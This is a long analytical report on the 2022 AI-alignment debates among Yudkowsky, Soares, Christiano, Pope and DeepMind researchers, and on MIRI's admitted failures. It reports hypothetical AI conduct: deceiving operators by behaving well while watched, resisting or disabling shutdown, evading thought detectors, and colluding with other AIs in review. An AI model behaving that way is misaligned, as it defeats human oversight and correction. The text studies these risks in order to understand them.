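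Yudkowsky argued that some problems would not appear in the safe setting. An AI can deceive its operators by behaving well only if it is clever enough to understand what they are looking for. He guessed that about half of the problems of superintelligence would first appear after this kind of deception had begun, when the operators could no longer take good behavior at face value. Researchers might provoke some of these problems early, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them accurately in the laboratory, and find solutions that still worked outside it.

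"AGI Ruin" argued that an AI faces a real choice about killing its programmers only once it expects to succeed. Before that, researchers can set up a toy version of that choice and train the system to refuse. Yudkowsky expected this training to produce local patches that would almost certainly fail in a superintelligence. He also thought AI abilities would probably grow so fast that many safeguards would fail at about the same time.

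Christiano expected AI capabilities to rise more gradually. He thought that before any AI could wipe out humanity with nanotechnology, weaker ones would have transformed research or killed people in more mundane ways. He expected AI systems to improve AI through the same kind of research that people do, and to get better at it gradually. In his "slow" takeoff, the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one. That implies growth of about 19 percent a year, which is fast by ordinary standards, but a takeoff at this pace would still give people a series of somewhat less dangerous systems to study and use for alignment work.

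Pope likewise saw no reason why each advance in ability would break existing safeguards. Developers commonly train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, and he expected this method to work on networks of very different designs, perhaps after some adjustment, which he regarded as ordinary engineering.

A gradual rise helps only if people notice and repair faults along the way. If each of a hundred successive systems has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that none escapes is about 37 percent. If developers find and fix nine out of ten such faults before they do harm, that chance rises to about 90 percent. Yudkowsky's argument about deception matters here because a fault that makes a system hide its other faults could keep the chance near 37 percent, however slowly developers went.

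The DeepMind respondents were less worried than Yudkowsky about whether good behavior would carry over to dangerous situations. One asked why anyone would rely on that instead of training directly in those situations. Direct training works for dangers that people can survive and observe, but not if the first mistake kills them. Others proposed looking for early examples of problems in less intelligent systems, such as an AI that tampers with its own reward. This is more promising, although researchers can look only for problems that somebody has thought of.

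### Training on a goal does not instill it

Training adjusts a network according to a *loss function*, which scores how bad its outputs are. Yudkowsky argued that even a perfect loss function would not give the system the intended goal. His evidence was that evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives leave behind, but produced people who use contraception. In his view, this was the only known case of such a process producing a general intelligence, and humans did not adopt genetic fitness as their goal.

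Developers don't have a perfect loss function, either. An AI can earn a high rating by doing what its human raters want, by deceiving them, or by taking control of the ratings, and developers can't tell which from the rating alone. Raters also make systematic mistakes. If they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, an AI that learns their preferences perfectly will learn to be confidently wrong. Yudkowsky further argued that nobody knew how to make an AI care about the world itself instead of the evidence it receives, such as a webcam image that looks fine while something terrible happens outside the frame.

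Pope objected that evolution could not have rewarded early humans for wanting to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. A language model trained on human writing learns a great deal about human values, so its developers have something to reinforce. Evolution also could not punish a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, but developers can present an AI with a new temptation and penalize it for giving in. Pope's short answer to the problem was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". Developers also adjust the whole network directly, whereas evolution could only change the genes that guide how a brain develops and learns.

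These differences make human evolution weak evidence about what a particular training method will produce. But the ratings are a problem for Pope's advice, because developers can penalize only the bad actions they recognize, and an AI that understands human values could use this knowledge to please its raters without adopting the values itself. His objections make a bad outcome less certain, but they don't show that training will produce the right goals.

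The DeepMind respondents mostly agreed with Yudkowsky that training on a goal does not reliably instill it and that no dependable signal shows whether an output is aligned. But one thought Yudkowsky had overstated the first point, writing that in theory and in experiments, training a system toward something usually does make it pursue that thing more, even if this does not automatically produce the right inner goals.

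### The sharp left turn

Yudkowsky expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its alignment, so he did not expect slightly wrong goals to improve as the AI became more capable. His reason was that false beliefs cause errors that training can correct, while bad goals need not. An AI that misjudges how fast things fall will make wrong predictions, and training will fix the mistake. But if its goal agrees with its makers' wishes in every test and differs only elsewhere, training has no error to correct. He also thought that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which many kinds of training can find, and that alignment has no such core.

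That summer, Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* expanded this into what he called the "sharp left turn". He compared good thinking to a well that systems slide into, because learning to reason accurately helps with almost any task. In his view, accurate reasoning does not determine which goal a system pursues, and no similar well draws that goal toward what people want.

Soares imagined a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives that the staff describe in English, and let certain characters remove them from a game. They don't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and they answer moral questions well. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes able to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. It still avoids wishful thinking, as it was trained to, since accurate beliefs are useful for any goal.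 But its training to accept being switched off stops working, because it now understands that it can't achieve its goal while it is off.

Soares's argument did not require the AI to rewrite its own code. Humans cannot rewrite their own brains, yet they far outdo other animals in flying speed, altitude and cargo weight. Soares listed several replies he often heard, including that humans had pulled ahead just by inventing culture, and that nothing already embedded in human culture could pull ahead of humans in the same way. He chose not to argue the matter further there.

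Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the sudden leap in the human past gives no reason to expect one in AI. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die, and natural selection makes only slight changes to the next generation. In his account, humans leapt ahead when culture allowed them to keep what earlier generations had learned. AI training has no comparable bottleneck to remove, because a network keeps what it learns from one training step to the next.

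*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that a full explanation of one event in human history does not show that evolution can never be evidence about AI. Applying that standard consistently would mean discarding most historical comparisons. This is a fair objection to ruling out the analogy entirely. But someone who predicts a similar leap in AI still has to say what would cause it, and Pope had given a reason to think the human cause would be absent.

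In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes also laid out the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. He traced part of the disagreement to what each side assumes about supervision, since people have many more chances to correct an AI that learns under constant supervision than one that teaches itself for a long time. Byrnes was mostly pessimistic but suggested some approaches that might work. The DeepMind respondents split over the same question. One suggested that "help this agent" might be a fairly simple core for alignment after all, and another thought the sharp left turn unlikely.

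### Why an AI would resist correction

An AI with the wrong goal might do little harm if it let people switch it off and repair it. Researchers call this willingness *corrigibility*. Yudkowsky thought it conflicted with pursuing goals at all. A robot can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off.

Assigning a value to shutdown does not solve the problem of an AI that resists being switched off. Suppose a robot values delivering a coffee at 1, and there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its expected value is 0.9, which it can raise to 1 by disabling the switch. If its makers give shutdown a value below 1, the robot still gains by disabling the switch. If the value is above 1, the robot will press the switch itself instead of delivering the coffee. At exactly 1, it has no preference, so it has no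 reason to keep the switch working. Yudkowsky reported that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would accept shutdown without trying to bring it about.

If an AI wanted exactly what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through, they would not need an off switch. Yudkowsky ruled this out for a first attempt because he thought human values were too complicated to teach correctly without practice. Corrigibility, which means building an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down, looked somewhat less hopeless to him, but still lethally unworkable. He compared it to training a system on arithmetic until it grasps the general rules, and then trying to teach it that 222 plus 222 is 555. The exception may hold on familiar problems, but on others, what the system has learned about the rest of arithmetic will push it toward the correct answer.

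Yudkowsky had long used a test that combines these demands, and Soares repeated it in his post. An AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes great ability. If the AI makes strawberries rather than something else, its makers have shown that they can direct it. If it then stops, it is either corrigible or has a very accurate grasp of what people mean by doing nothing. Pope thought this was a strange goal to train for first. Humans develop many broad goals, and written records contain far more examples of people with such goals than of people devoted only to copying fruit. He would first train a system with more general goals and then direct it toward making the strawberries.

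The DeepMind respondents largely agreed that corrigibility conflicts with consequentialist reasoning, meaning choosing actions entirely by their expected results. But one of them rejected what seemed to be Yudkowsky's further belief that everything tends toward *pure* consequentialism. The group hoped to build corrigible systems by limiting how much AI reasons this way. The coffee example shows only what a perfectly single-minded agent would do. Humans have goals and still often accept correction, so Yudkowsky's argument also needs the claim that greater ability will make AI more single-minded than people are.

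### Why people would not catch the problem

Developers would not need to trust training if they could look inside the AI and see what it intended, but in 2022 they mostly could not. Yudkowsky complained that a graph of where a network was directing its attention did not answer the question "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" Even if a company learned that its medium-strength AI was planning to kill people, it might still have no idea how to build a stronger one that was not.

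Developers could also ruin a good detector by using it in training. If they penalize an AI whenever the detector finds a hostile thought, training encourages the AI to have fewer hostile thoughts, but also to have them in forms that the detector misses. An AI that knows people are watching can also choose its behavior to reassure them.

Yudkowsky thought that checking the AI's plans before carrying them out would fail for any plan powerful enough to save the world, because the AI would be relying on facts that people didn't know. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the complete design of an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air came out. He expected a superintelligence to exploit human minds in equally baffling ways, so he thought people could not safely contain it either.

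Yudkowsky also did not trust AIs to check one another. If they could reason about each other's code, they might strike bargains that people could not join or detect. For example, an AI that secretly wanted staples could submit a dangerous design for review by an AI that secretly wanted paperclips, and the reviewer might approve it in return for half the universe.

Christiano was more hopeful that people could check an AI's ideas for alignment research. A good solution is often easier to recognize than to find, as with a sudoku. If this is true of alignment research, people can use ideas from an AI they do not completely trust. One of the DeepMind respondents gave this as a reason to reject Yudkowsky's claim about plans, and another suggested that people might judge the reasoning behind an action when they could not foresee its consequences.

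How much AI can help with alignment depends on whether people can check its work. They can test a faster program by running it, and they can check a proof line by line. A method for controlling a future superintelligence is harder to check, because the decisive test is using it on a superintelligence, when failure could be catastrophic. AI could still do useful work on the parts that people can test, but Yudkowsky had argued in his earlier debates with Ngo that an AI able to help enough would already be dangerous.

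Several DeepMind respondents thought Yudkowsky undervalued looking inside AI systems. They accepted that finding a murderous plan would not by itself produce a safe AI. But one expected conclusive evidence from an existing prototype to change the situation "massively", because companies and the wider world would talk about the danger very differently. Another doubted that training a system against a detector of unaligned thoughts would necessarily make it deceptive, since it might just as well become aligned.

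### How the DeepMind researchers rated the argument

The DeepMind respondents also rated how much they agreed with each point. The table shows the points they agreed with most, disagreed with most, and were most divided on. It leaves out the points in between and the final seven.

| Part of the argument | Most agreement | Most divided | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal AI and pivotal acts (1–9) | Human ability is no ceiling; an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over; abilities spread beyond their intended use | The world can't just decide not to build AGI; narrow AI is not enough; no weak pivotal act exists; a pivotal act takes dangerous ability | A pivotal act is necessary |
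| Safe training, dangerous use (10–15) | Some problems appear only in dangerous settings | Many problems appear only at high intelligence; fast gains break many safeguards at once | |
| Goals and corrigibility (16–24) | Training on a goal does not instill it; no reliable signal of alignment exists; corrigibility conflicts with goal-seeking | Developers can't control inner goals; abilities generalize further than alignment; alignment has no simple core | Researchers confuse two approaches to alignment, and neither can work |
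| Inspection (25–33) | A powerful AI considers options that people can't foresee | No plan that people can check is powerful enough; human language is not enough to train on; AI concepts are utterly alien | |
| Several AIs and containment (34–36) | Human weaknesses make containment difficult | Several AIs would act as one | |

The ratings need some care because the eight were a subset of the team and spoke only for themselves, and some of them rated one- or two-sentence summaries instead of the original points. They also gave each point a single rating, though they often agreed with it as Yudkowsky had written it but disagreed about how much danger followed. The organizers regretted not asking about these separately. They hoped other groups would run the same survey, but apparently none did.

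The respondents accepted many of the individual hazards but were divided on whether these would arrive suddenly and defeat every safeguard. They mostly rejected Yudkowsky's account of what a first powerful AI would have to accomplish.

### What "very unlikely" requires

A reader can accept the first critical try, the flaws in human ratings and the difficulty of corrigibility, and still be uncertain whether people will survive. To conclude that survival is *very unlikely*, the reader has to believe four further things:

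- Only a very powerful AI can end the danger, because people will not hold other builders back by weaker means.
- An AI's abilities will outrun its alignment so far, or so suddenly, that what people learned from earlier systems no longer protects them.
- AI will become able to defeat people before it can give them enough help with alignment.
- People will not detect the problem in time, or will be unable to fix what they find.

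The evolution analogy is not on this list. Someone can agree with Pope about evolution and still believe that nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals. The DeepMind respondents said their own disagreements depended on much the same questions, including how powerful an AI must be to save the world and whether AI will be useful for alignment before it is good at deception.

The conclusion needs high confidence in all four claims. Someone who gives each an independent 80 percent chance should give the whole argument only about 41 percent, while 97 percent for each gives about 89 percent. The claims are not really independent, since sudden gains in ability would also make problems harder to detect, so the combined figure is higher than multiplication suggests. People could also die in some way that the argument leaves out, so the chance of survival could be lower than the remaining probability.

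Shah, who went on to lead AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, was "uncertain". In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that many arguments make catastrophically wrong goals plausible enough to justify a great deal of work to prevent them. But he knew of no particularly compelling argument that such goals arise by default.

Yudkowsky thought uncertainty about alignment was a reason to expect failure, because first attempts at hard problems usually fail and only the first attempt at alignment would count. People who take on a hard problem for the first time usually underestimate it. The scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, for example, hoped to make significant progress on machine language, abstract concepts and self-improvement in a single summer. They could learn from their disappointment, but a lethal AI would leave its builders no chance to do so.

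Pope drew the opposite lesson from the history of machine learning. Neural networks had worked much better than Yudkowsky and many veterans of the field expected, and he thought people who had overestimated the difficulty of getting them to work might also be overestimating the difficulty of alignment. He also doubted the comparison with rockets, since engineers can often swap parts of a neural network without breaking it. But the surprises he cited were mainly about making AI capable. They are good evidence about alignment only if aligning AI is similar to making it capable, which Yudkowsky and Soares denied.

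Soares was pessimistic because he believed that almost nobody was working on the hardest parts of alignment, and that most people would not see the need to until it was too late. The difficulty of the problem alone would not have destroyed his hope, because he did not consider it extraordinary. He thought alignment was a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, perhaps somewhat trickier than usual because people would probably have to master general intelligence before they had much experience working with it.

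## Which failures did MIRI's leaders admit as their own?

People who admit failure can mean that an effort was *unsuccessful*, *mistaken* given what people knew at the time, or *harmful*. For example, a doctor whose patient dies may have given the best available treatment, missed a test result that pointed to a better one, or prescribed something that hastened the death.

MIRI's leaders admitted freely and often that they had been unsuccessful, but they said much less about whether they had been mistaken or had done harm. The outcome alone can show that an effort was unsuccessful. Showing that it was mistaken requires looking at what people knew when they chose it, and showing that it was harmful requires working out what would have happened without it.

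### The research push of 2017

MIRI published its first research agenda, on agent foundations, in 2014. By 2017 its leaders thought they had found a faster approach to the same kind of problem, based on ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described the new work in general terms but withheld the technical details.

The most ambitious part was a search for a new way to build AI. Gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a neural network during training, works for a huge range of tasks, but it produces systems that nobody understands. MIRI wanted an equally general method that would produce systems people could understand and direct from the start. It did not have to be as fast or efficient as gradient descent, and Soares said it would not be sorting pictures of cats anytime soon. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell,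 a programming language with strict rules about what kind of data each part of a program can handle, and often reasoned about it using type theory, the branch of logic behind those rules.

They hoped to gain "deconfusion", which Soares defined as becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At ten, he had been confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, but by twenty he had learned the better concepts that mathematicians had worked out and was no longer confused. He thought that AI researchers, including himself, were still confused in this way about ideas as basic as "optimization" and "aiming".

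This goal made progress hard to measure. Soares acknowledged that judging the work would mostly require abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He was still hopeful, writing that nobody on the project expected it to end soon and that some thought it might eventually lead to a way to address the whole list of basic alignment problems.

### Keeping the results inside

In the same post, Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results internal unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

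One reason was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and Soares did not think he could tell in advance which discoveries would do so. Some might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number. It protects against rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, so MIRI could safely publish a discovery like it. Others might be like probability theory, which cannot recognize a cat by itself but was central to inventing programs that can, and discoveries of that kind might bring AGI closer.

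The same worry also affected how MIRI's researchers thought. They reported avoiding ideas whose dangers they had not had time to consider, and thinking more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Soares added that writing up half-formed ideas took time and helped few outsiders.

He acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get criticism from researchers elsewhere, and that those researchers would lose the benefit of its ideas. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought that secrecy would speed up the research overall. One reader, recommending the update in *On MIRI's new research directions*, found the policy "quite sensible" because it would help people focus.

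### "Largely failed"

At the end of 2019, MIRI's leaders reported steady progress but were disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's annual update, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the outcome more mildly as "less concrete progress than we expected".

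Soares did not know why the project had failed. MIRI might have carried out the research badly, the subject might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be flawed. He gave up on the project partly because the work was moving too slowly for the time he thought remained before AGI, so he preferred to look for something with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems.

The verdict was therefore a judgment about the project's prospects, not a report that a decisive experiment had failed. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Some staff tried to rescue the project, others moved to different research, and a few left because their skills no longer fitted MIRI's plans. Work on agent foundations continued. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, but that also paid for its other research and for moving staff out of the city during the pandemic.

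MIRI described its largest project more bluntly than most organizations that depend on donations do. But Soares named two possible causes that would have been MIRI's fault, poor execution and flawed theory, without saying whether either was to blame. After the setback, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most of the other proposals they had seen, and they expected their next work to differ from the research popular elsewhere.

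In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee speaking only personally admitted that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had yielded essentially nothing, but still called it "absolutely the right bet". This may have been a later project than the one Soares gave up on in 2020, since the dates do not quite match.

### The admissions of 2022

In the April and June posts, Yudkowsky admitted at least six failures of his own or MIRI's.

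| What he admitted | Where | Kind of admission |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI did not solve alignment | "Death with Dignity" | Unsuccessful |
| Years of trying not to alarm people had not worked | "Death with Dignity" | Unsuccessful |
| He failed to teach his followers what he knew | "Death with Dignity" | Unsuccessful, perhaps harmful |
| MIRI found no coherent formula for an agent that accepts shutdown | "AGI Ruin", point 23 | Unsuccessful |
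| He did not know how to train others to notice lethal problems unprompted | "AGI Ruin", point 39 | Unsuccessful |
| He tried very hard to replace himself and could not | "AGI Ruin", point 41 | Unsuccessful |

The broadest admission came from Yudkowsky, who wrote that his attempt to avoid alarming people had not particularly worked, "like everything else I've tried". When a reader of "AGI Ruin" objected to its insults, he answered that he had spent years being politer, and that people had nodded along and gone on living their lives. Bensinger later explained that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed because it had produced some results, but too slowly to help humanity survive. He cautioned that neither had reviewed his comment.

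Yudkowsky's admission about his followers goes further than the rest. An imagined questioner suggests that some of his self-proclaimed fans might not be safe to stand next to if they thought the world was ending. He replies that he failed to teach them what he knows, and that with hindsight he "would have warned them not to try". He seems to mean they should not have tried to reason as consequentialists. He comes close to saying that his teaching made some people more dangerous. But he says he would have needed his present knowledge to act differently, so he does not admit that he misjudged anything at the time.

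Yudkowsky also cited one of these failures, MIRI's unsuccessful search for a formula, as evidence that corrigibility runs counter to goal-seeking. Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the failure was "not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable. He wrote that society had put very little effort into the problem, and that MIRI would probably be unable to make significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve.

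The more likely MIRI was to find a solution to corrigibility if one existed, the more strongly its failure suggests that none exists. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that corrigibility has a workable solution. If MIRI could be expected to find nine out of ten such solutions, its failure should lower the reader's estimate to about 9 percent. If MIRI could be expected to find one in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 47 percent.

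These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to MIRI's work as a whole. The more its leaders blame their own methods, the weaker their failure is as evidence that alignment is difficult. Yudkowsky wanted to argue that alignment is extremely difficult, which gave him a reason not to examine the methods too closely. Of the three causes Soares had considered in 2020, the April post mentions only the difficulty of the problem.

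### Could nobody else have written the list?

In point 39 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked out the dangers of AI from "the null string", a programmer's term for empty input, meaning that nobody had needed to persuade him. He found it hard to hope for much from researchers who had waited for somebody else's argument, and he did not know how to teach them to see the dangers without one.

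In point 41 he applied this to the list itself. He wrote that reading and agreeing with it could not make anyone a core alignment researcher, because only someone who could have written it unprompted was his equal. Apparently nobody had, although he had been busy with other things for about five years. He said somebody might know all of it but be bad at writing, though he was not particularly hopeful. He concluded that humanity still had only one person who could write such a list, and added that he was too unwell to be a star researcher.

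Yudkowsky's admission that he had failed to train a successor is odd because it was also a claim that no one could replace him. If other people could have written the list, he had failed less badly than he thought.

Evan Hubinger, whose overview of eleven alignment proposals MIRI had promoted in 2020, called the complaint "ridiculously unfair". He argued that nobody else would have produced the same list, because anyone who writes one has to choose what to include. He was confident that every core technical idea in it had already appeared in work by himself, Christiano, Ngo or Garrabrant. He went through the first 36 points and either matched each with an earlier text or said it only answered a particular bad plan. Then he chose three at random and quoted the earlier passages. Another reader mostly accepted two of the matches but thought the third passage was about something else.

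Yudkowsky invited Hubinger to name difficulties the list had left out, and Hubinger quickly gave five. One was that inspectors could not verify that a finished AI was safe, even with perfect tools for looking inside it, unless they had access to its training. During training, the AI might have hidden its deception as thoroughly as a cipher hides a message. Yudkowsky thought his own points were more central, but he urged Hubinger to turn the five into a post and keep going for as long as he could.

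Yudkowsky also took back part of the claim about the null string after a reader remarked that it did not fit his published account of his youth. He amended it to a "nearly empty string" of social input, and credited the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, among others, with telling him that the subject was important.

Christiano thought that Yudkowsky had mainly collected existing points for rhetoric or teaching, and that other researchers, who were making more careful arguments elsewhere, had no particular reason to prioritize such a list. His example was a report from his own Alignment Research Center on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. By his count, it described at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones in "AGI Ruin". About half of the ten were not in "AGI Ruin", and he considered those more important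 to realistic plans.

These replies make it hard to maintain that only Yudkowsky could see such problems. He could still say that nobody had seen them without his help, since many of the people involved had read him or worked with him. One commenter guessed that he regarded Hubinger's best-known paper as a publishable version of an idea he had already had. But Yudkowsky had done so much to create the field that hardly anyone in it could count as having worked without his help, which makes this a poor test of whether he had trained anyone.

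### "Somebody needed to try"

In the April post, Yudkowsky wrote that people at MIRI were not sad that they had tried to prevent the catastrophe. He thought it would have been much sadder to die wondering whether alignment would have been easy if anyone had made a serious effort. Before MIRI tried, he wrote, nobody could be certain that the real problems would be too hard for it, and "Somebody needed to try at all, in case that was all it took." He asked what else MIRI should have done, except pick easy, irrelevant problems on which it could create an illusion of progress.

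If there was even a small chance of preventing human extinction for a few million dollars a year, the attempt was worth making, even though it failed. But this argument supports any serious attempt at alignment, so it gives no reason to prefer MIRI's choice of research to another, or to do the research in secret.

Yudkowsky also described MIRI's work as "the only attempt at solving them that would ever be made". But in 2018 Soares had written that others were also taking a "straight shot" at the core problems, and gave Christiano, then at OpenAI, as an example. By April 2022 Yudkowsky thought Christiano's schemes had no chance of working. But by Yudkowsky's own account MIRI's attempt had failed too, so poor prospects can't be the reason for not counting Christiano's work as an attempt.

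The 2018 post defends the secrecy better than the April one does. Soares had considered the drawbacks and judged them worth accepting. He predicted that secrecy would make the research faster, and two years later he gave up on the research partly because it was too slow. This does not prove him wrong, since the research might have been even slower in public, but the 2020 update did not discuss whether secrecy had helped. Outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory or in how MIRI carried it out. Without them, Soares could not tell whether either was to blame. Outsiders could not tell from the update either, because it omitted the details of what MIRI had built.

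Soares had also written in 2018 that secrecy would matter less if existing deep learning research was already on the brink of AGI, because MIRI's ideas would then be less likely to affect how fast AI advanced. Most of the value of its research would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. He did not want to rely on this possibility because people at MIRI disagreed about how soon AGI would come.

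That passage is also the best evidence about whether MIRI was wrong to put so little effort into machine learning. Its leaders had considered neural networks, but thought that an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align, however much researchers improved the reliability of existing systems. MIRI also employed Hubinger, who studied other people's proposals for aligning such systems. But its largest project could succeed only if its staff found new foundations for AI before anyone built AGI on the old ones, and if the leading developers then adopted the new ones. Soares knew in 2018 that AGI might come too soon for this, and the speed of progress already alarmed some of his colleagues.

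When Yudkowsky asked what else MIRI could have done, he assumed that its leaders had correctly judged which problems were real. Christiano disputed that judgment. He thought Yudkowsky was unreasonably pessimistic about understanding neural networks and "mostly ignorant about the current state of the field". If Christiano was right, MIRI's distance from machine learning had made its leaders worse at judging whether work on neural networks was hopeless.

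Some critics had objected before anyone knew how the research would turn out. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai returned to his old debates with Yudkowsky about MIRI's plan, around 2013, to build a world-altering Friendly AI itself. He expected a defender to say that nobody could have known then how hard alignment would be. Some objections did not depend on knowing this. One critic on LessWrong had opposed MIRI's move into AI research when it was still called the Singularity Institute, arguing that it had fewer resources than its competitors and would have to choose a design it could predictably make safe, while they could choose whatever worked best.

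This shows that people could reasonably have called MIRI's plan a mistake at the time, a criticism the no-regret passage does not address. It does not prove that a different plan would have solved alignment.

Yudkowsky also left open whether MIRI had done harm, and in April he did not discuss what its early activities had led to. According to an account from the debate over *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Shane Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced its founders to the investor Peter Thiel. If the account is right, Yudkowsky's talks and introductions helped create DeepMind, which he expected in April 2022 to destroy the world. A commenter in the debate doubted that MIRI's own plan to build Friendly AI had done much to speed up the race, and pointed out that Yudkowsky could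 have pursued it without giving talks or making introductions.

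## How far did they blame the research field, its funders and the AI companies?

Yudkowsky "admitted defeat" in April 2022, in the words of TIME (2023). Two months later, in "AGI Ruin", he blamed most of that defeat on other people. Two of the last six points in that post concern his own failure to train a successor. In the other four he criticizes AI safety researchers, their funders and the organizations that employ them. How far these criticisms excuse MIRI depends on whether better choices by anyone could have led to survival, a question Yudkowsky and Soares answered differently.

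### Research that was sure to succeed

In point 38, Yudkowsky wrote that the field of AI safety was not being "remotely productive" on its lethal problems. He thought nearly everyone in it worked on problems where they could appear to succeed, publish a paper saying so and get funding. Someone who took on a harder problem would probably fail, with nothing to show for it except that humanity might die with slightly more dignity. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. If funders give grants to people who publish, those who choose easy problems stay in the field and the others run out of money.

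He added that the field could not recognize real progress if it happened, so a billion dollars would buy mostly noise that would drown out the little progress people were making elsewhere.

Yudkowsky had been more specific in the September 2021 chat, when a guest asked how he felt about the growth of the safety community. "Very grim", he answered. He said that people liked projects they knew would work and lead to a paper, and that this ruled out all real research from the start. He made some exceptions. He thought Christiano's basic ideas were all wrong, but said that few others were even trying to have any, and that with ten more people like him "something might go right". He expected Olah to get too little done too late, but thought his work at least led toward something important. Stuart Armstrong had helped to state more exactly the problem of making an AI that accepts shutdown. Jessica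 Taylor, formerly of MIRI, had proposed quantilization, in which an AI picks at random among the better actions open to it instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, so it is less likely to do something extreme. Yudkowsky called the rest a "vast desert" of work that seemed to him mostly fake, pointless or predictable.

He used "predictable" to mean that a paper taught him nothing he could not have said before anyone wrote it. Only he can apply that test, and he gave the guests no list of papers that had failed it. Christiano thought him poorly informed about the current state of the field.

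A guest replied that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky suspected that the guest simply expected AGI to come later and alignment to be easier. He said he valued small steps as much as anyone if there were decades to take them. Part of the charge against the field therefore depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive, since the same research program could be sensible if AGI were forty years away but negligent if it were five.

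Others agreed that the field was failing but drew a different conclusion. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers and warns that alignment is not on track. Current methods rely on people to supervise AI systems, which they will not be able to do once those systems surpass them. But its author is optimistic, considers this a machine learning problem that researchers can study on real systems as those systems improve, and wants a much larger effort. If experiments can show which ideas work, the field does have a way to recognize progress, and a billion dollars could fund useful research.

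### Plans that miss the hard part

Five weeks after "AGI Ruin", Soares (2022) went through other researchers' proposals by name in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He asked whether each one dealt with the sharp left turn, the point at which an AI's abilities begin to carry over to new situations but its alignment does not. Most of the post consists of imaginary conversations. Soares warned that he probably misunderstood the real people in important ways. He had not shown most of them what he had written, because asking for comments had delayed publication.

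Owen Cotton-Barratt had suggested training AI systems to be truthful, so that people could simply ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knew how to keep a powerful AI aimed at any goal. He thought that even an AI meant only to make as much diamond as possible would end up pursuing a different goal once it became capable enough. Diamond is carbon atoms in a known arrangement, but truth is much harder to specify because it depends on what the operators believe and on which ways of explaining an AI's unfamiliar concepts to them count as manipulation.

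Another proposal, eliciting latent knowledge, came from Christiano's research center. It would train a second system to report what the first one knows, including any thoughts of deceiving people. Soares compared this to scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scanner might decode vision well for millions of years, then fail when one species suddenly invented language and abstract mathematics. If the second system kept up, it would be as powerful as the first, and people would need a reason to trust it too.

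Eric Drexler wanted to divide the work among narrow AI services that wouldn't pursue goals of their own. Soares expected the services to be too weak to matter, unless one of them contained enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem. Hubinger had suggested finding a training method that produces capable, aligned AI and publishing it for everyone to use. Soares thought this assumed a solution and then added two more steps.

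Stuart Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman explained their own plan, which was to start with ordinary products, such as image classifiers that ask for help when a picture is ambiguous, like a smiling face with "SAD" written across it. After years of work, Armstrong had concluded that the key insights would now come from practical experiments rather than philosophy or mathematics. Soares called asking for help a fine, simple tool that people should use, but could not see how it would help point an AGI at a goal. Bensinger worried that calling such work "alignment" would make the real problem look nearly solved.

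Soares credited plans that would matter if they worked. John Wentworth suspected that the world favors certain concepts, that any mind would therefore come to use them, and that people could learn to recognize them inside an AI. Soares doubted this, but agreed that it would solve a big part of the problem if it were true. He also endorsed research into what happens inside neural networks, though he thought the researchers were aiming too low. He thought Garrabrant and Kosoy, whom MIRI supported, were working on the right confusions, but he expected research like theirs to need a century at the pace of the previous decade. He wondered whether fifty people could make the progress that three to six had not made.

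He took care not to accuse anyone. He called everyone he discussed "highly commendable" and rejected the idea that someone who makes a bad attempt at a problem deserves more blame than someone who never tries. He objected to how the field as a whole divided its effort. If a hundred fairly independent projects had all worked on the central problem, he would have started to think the odds might be good. If each project had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63 percent with a hundred independent projects and about 5 percent with five.

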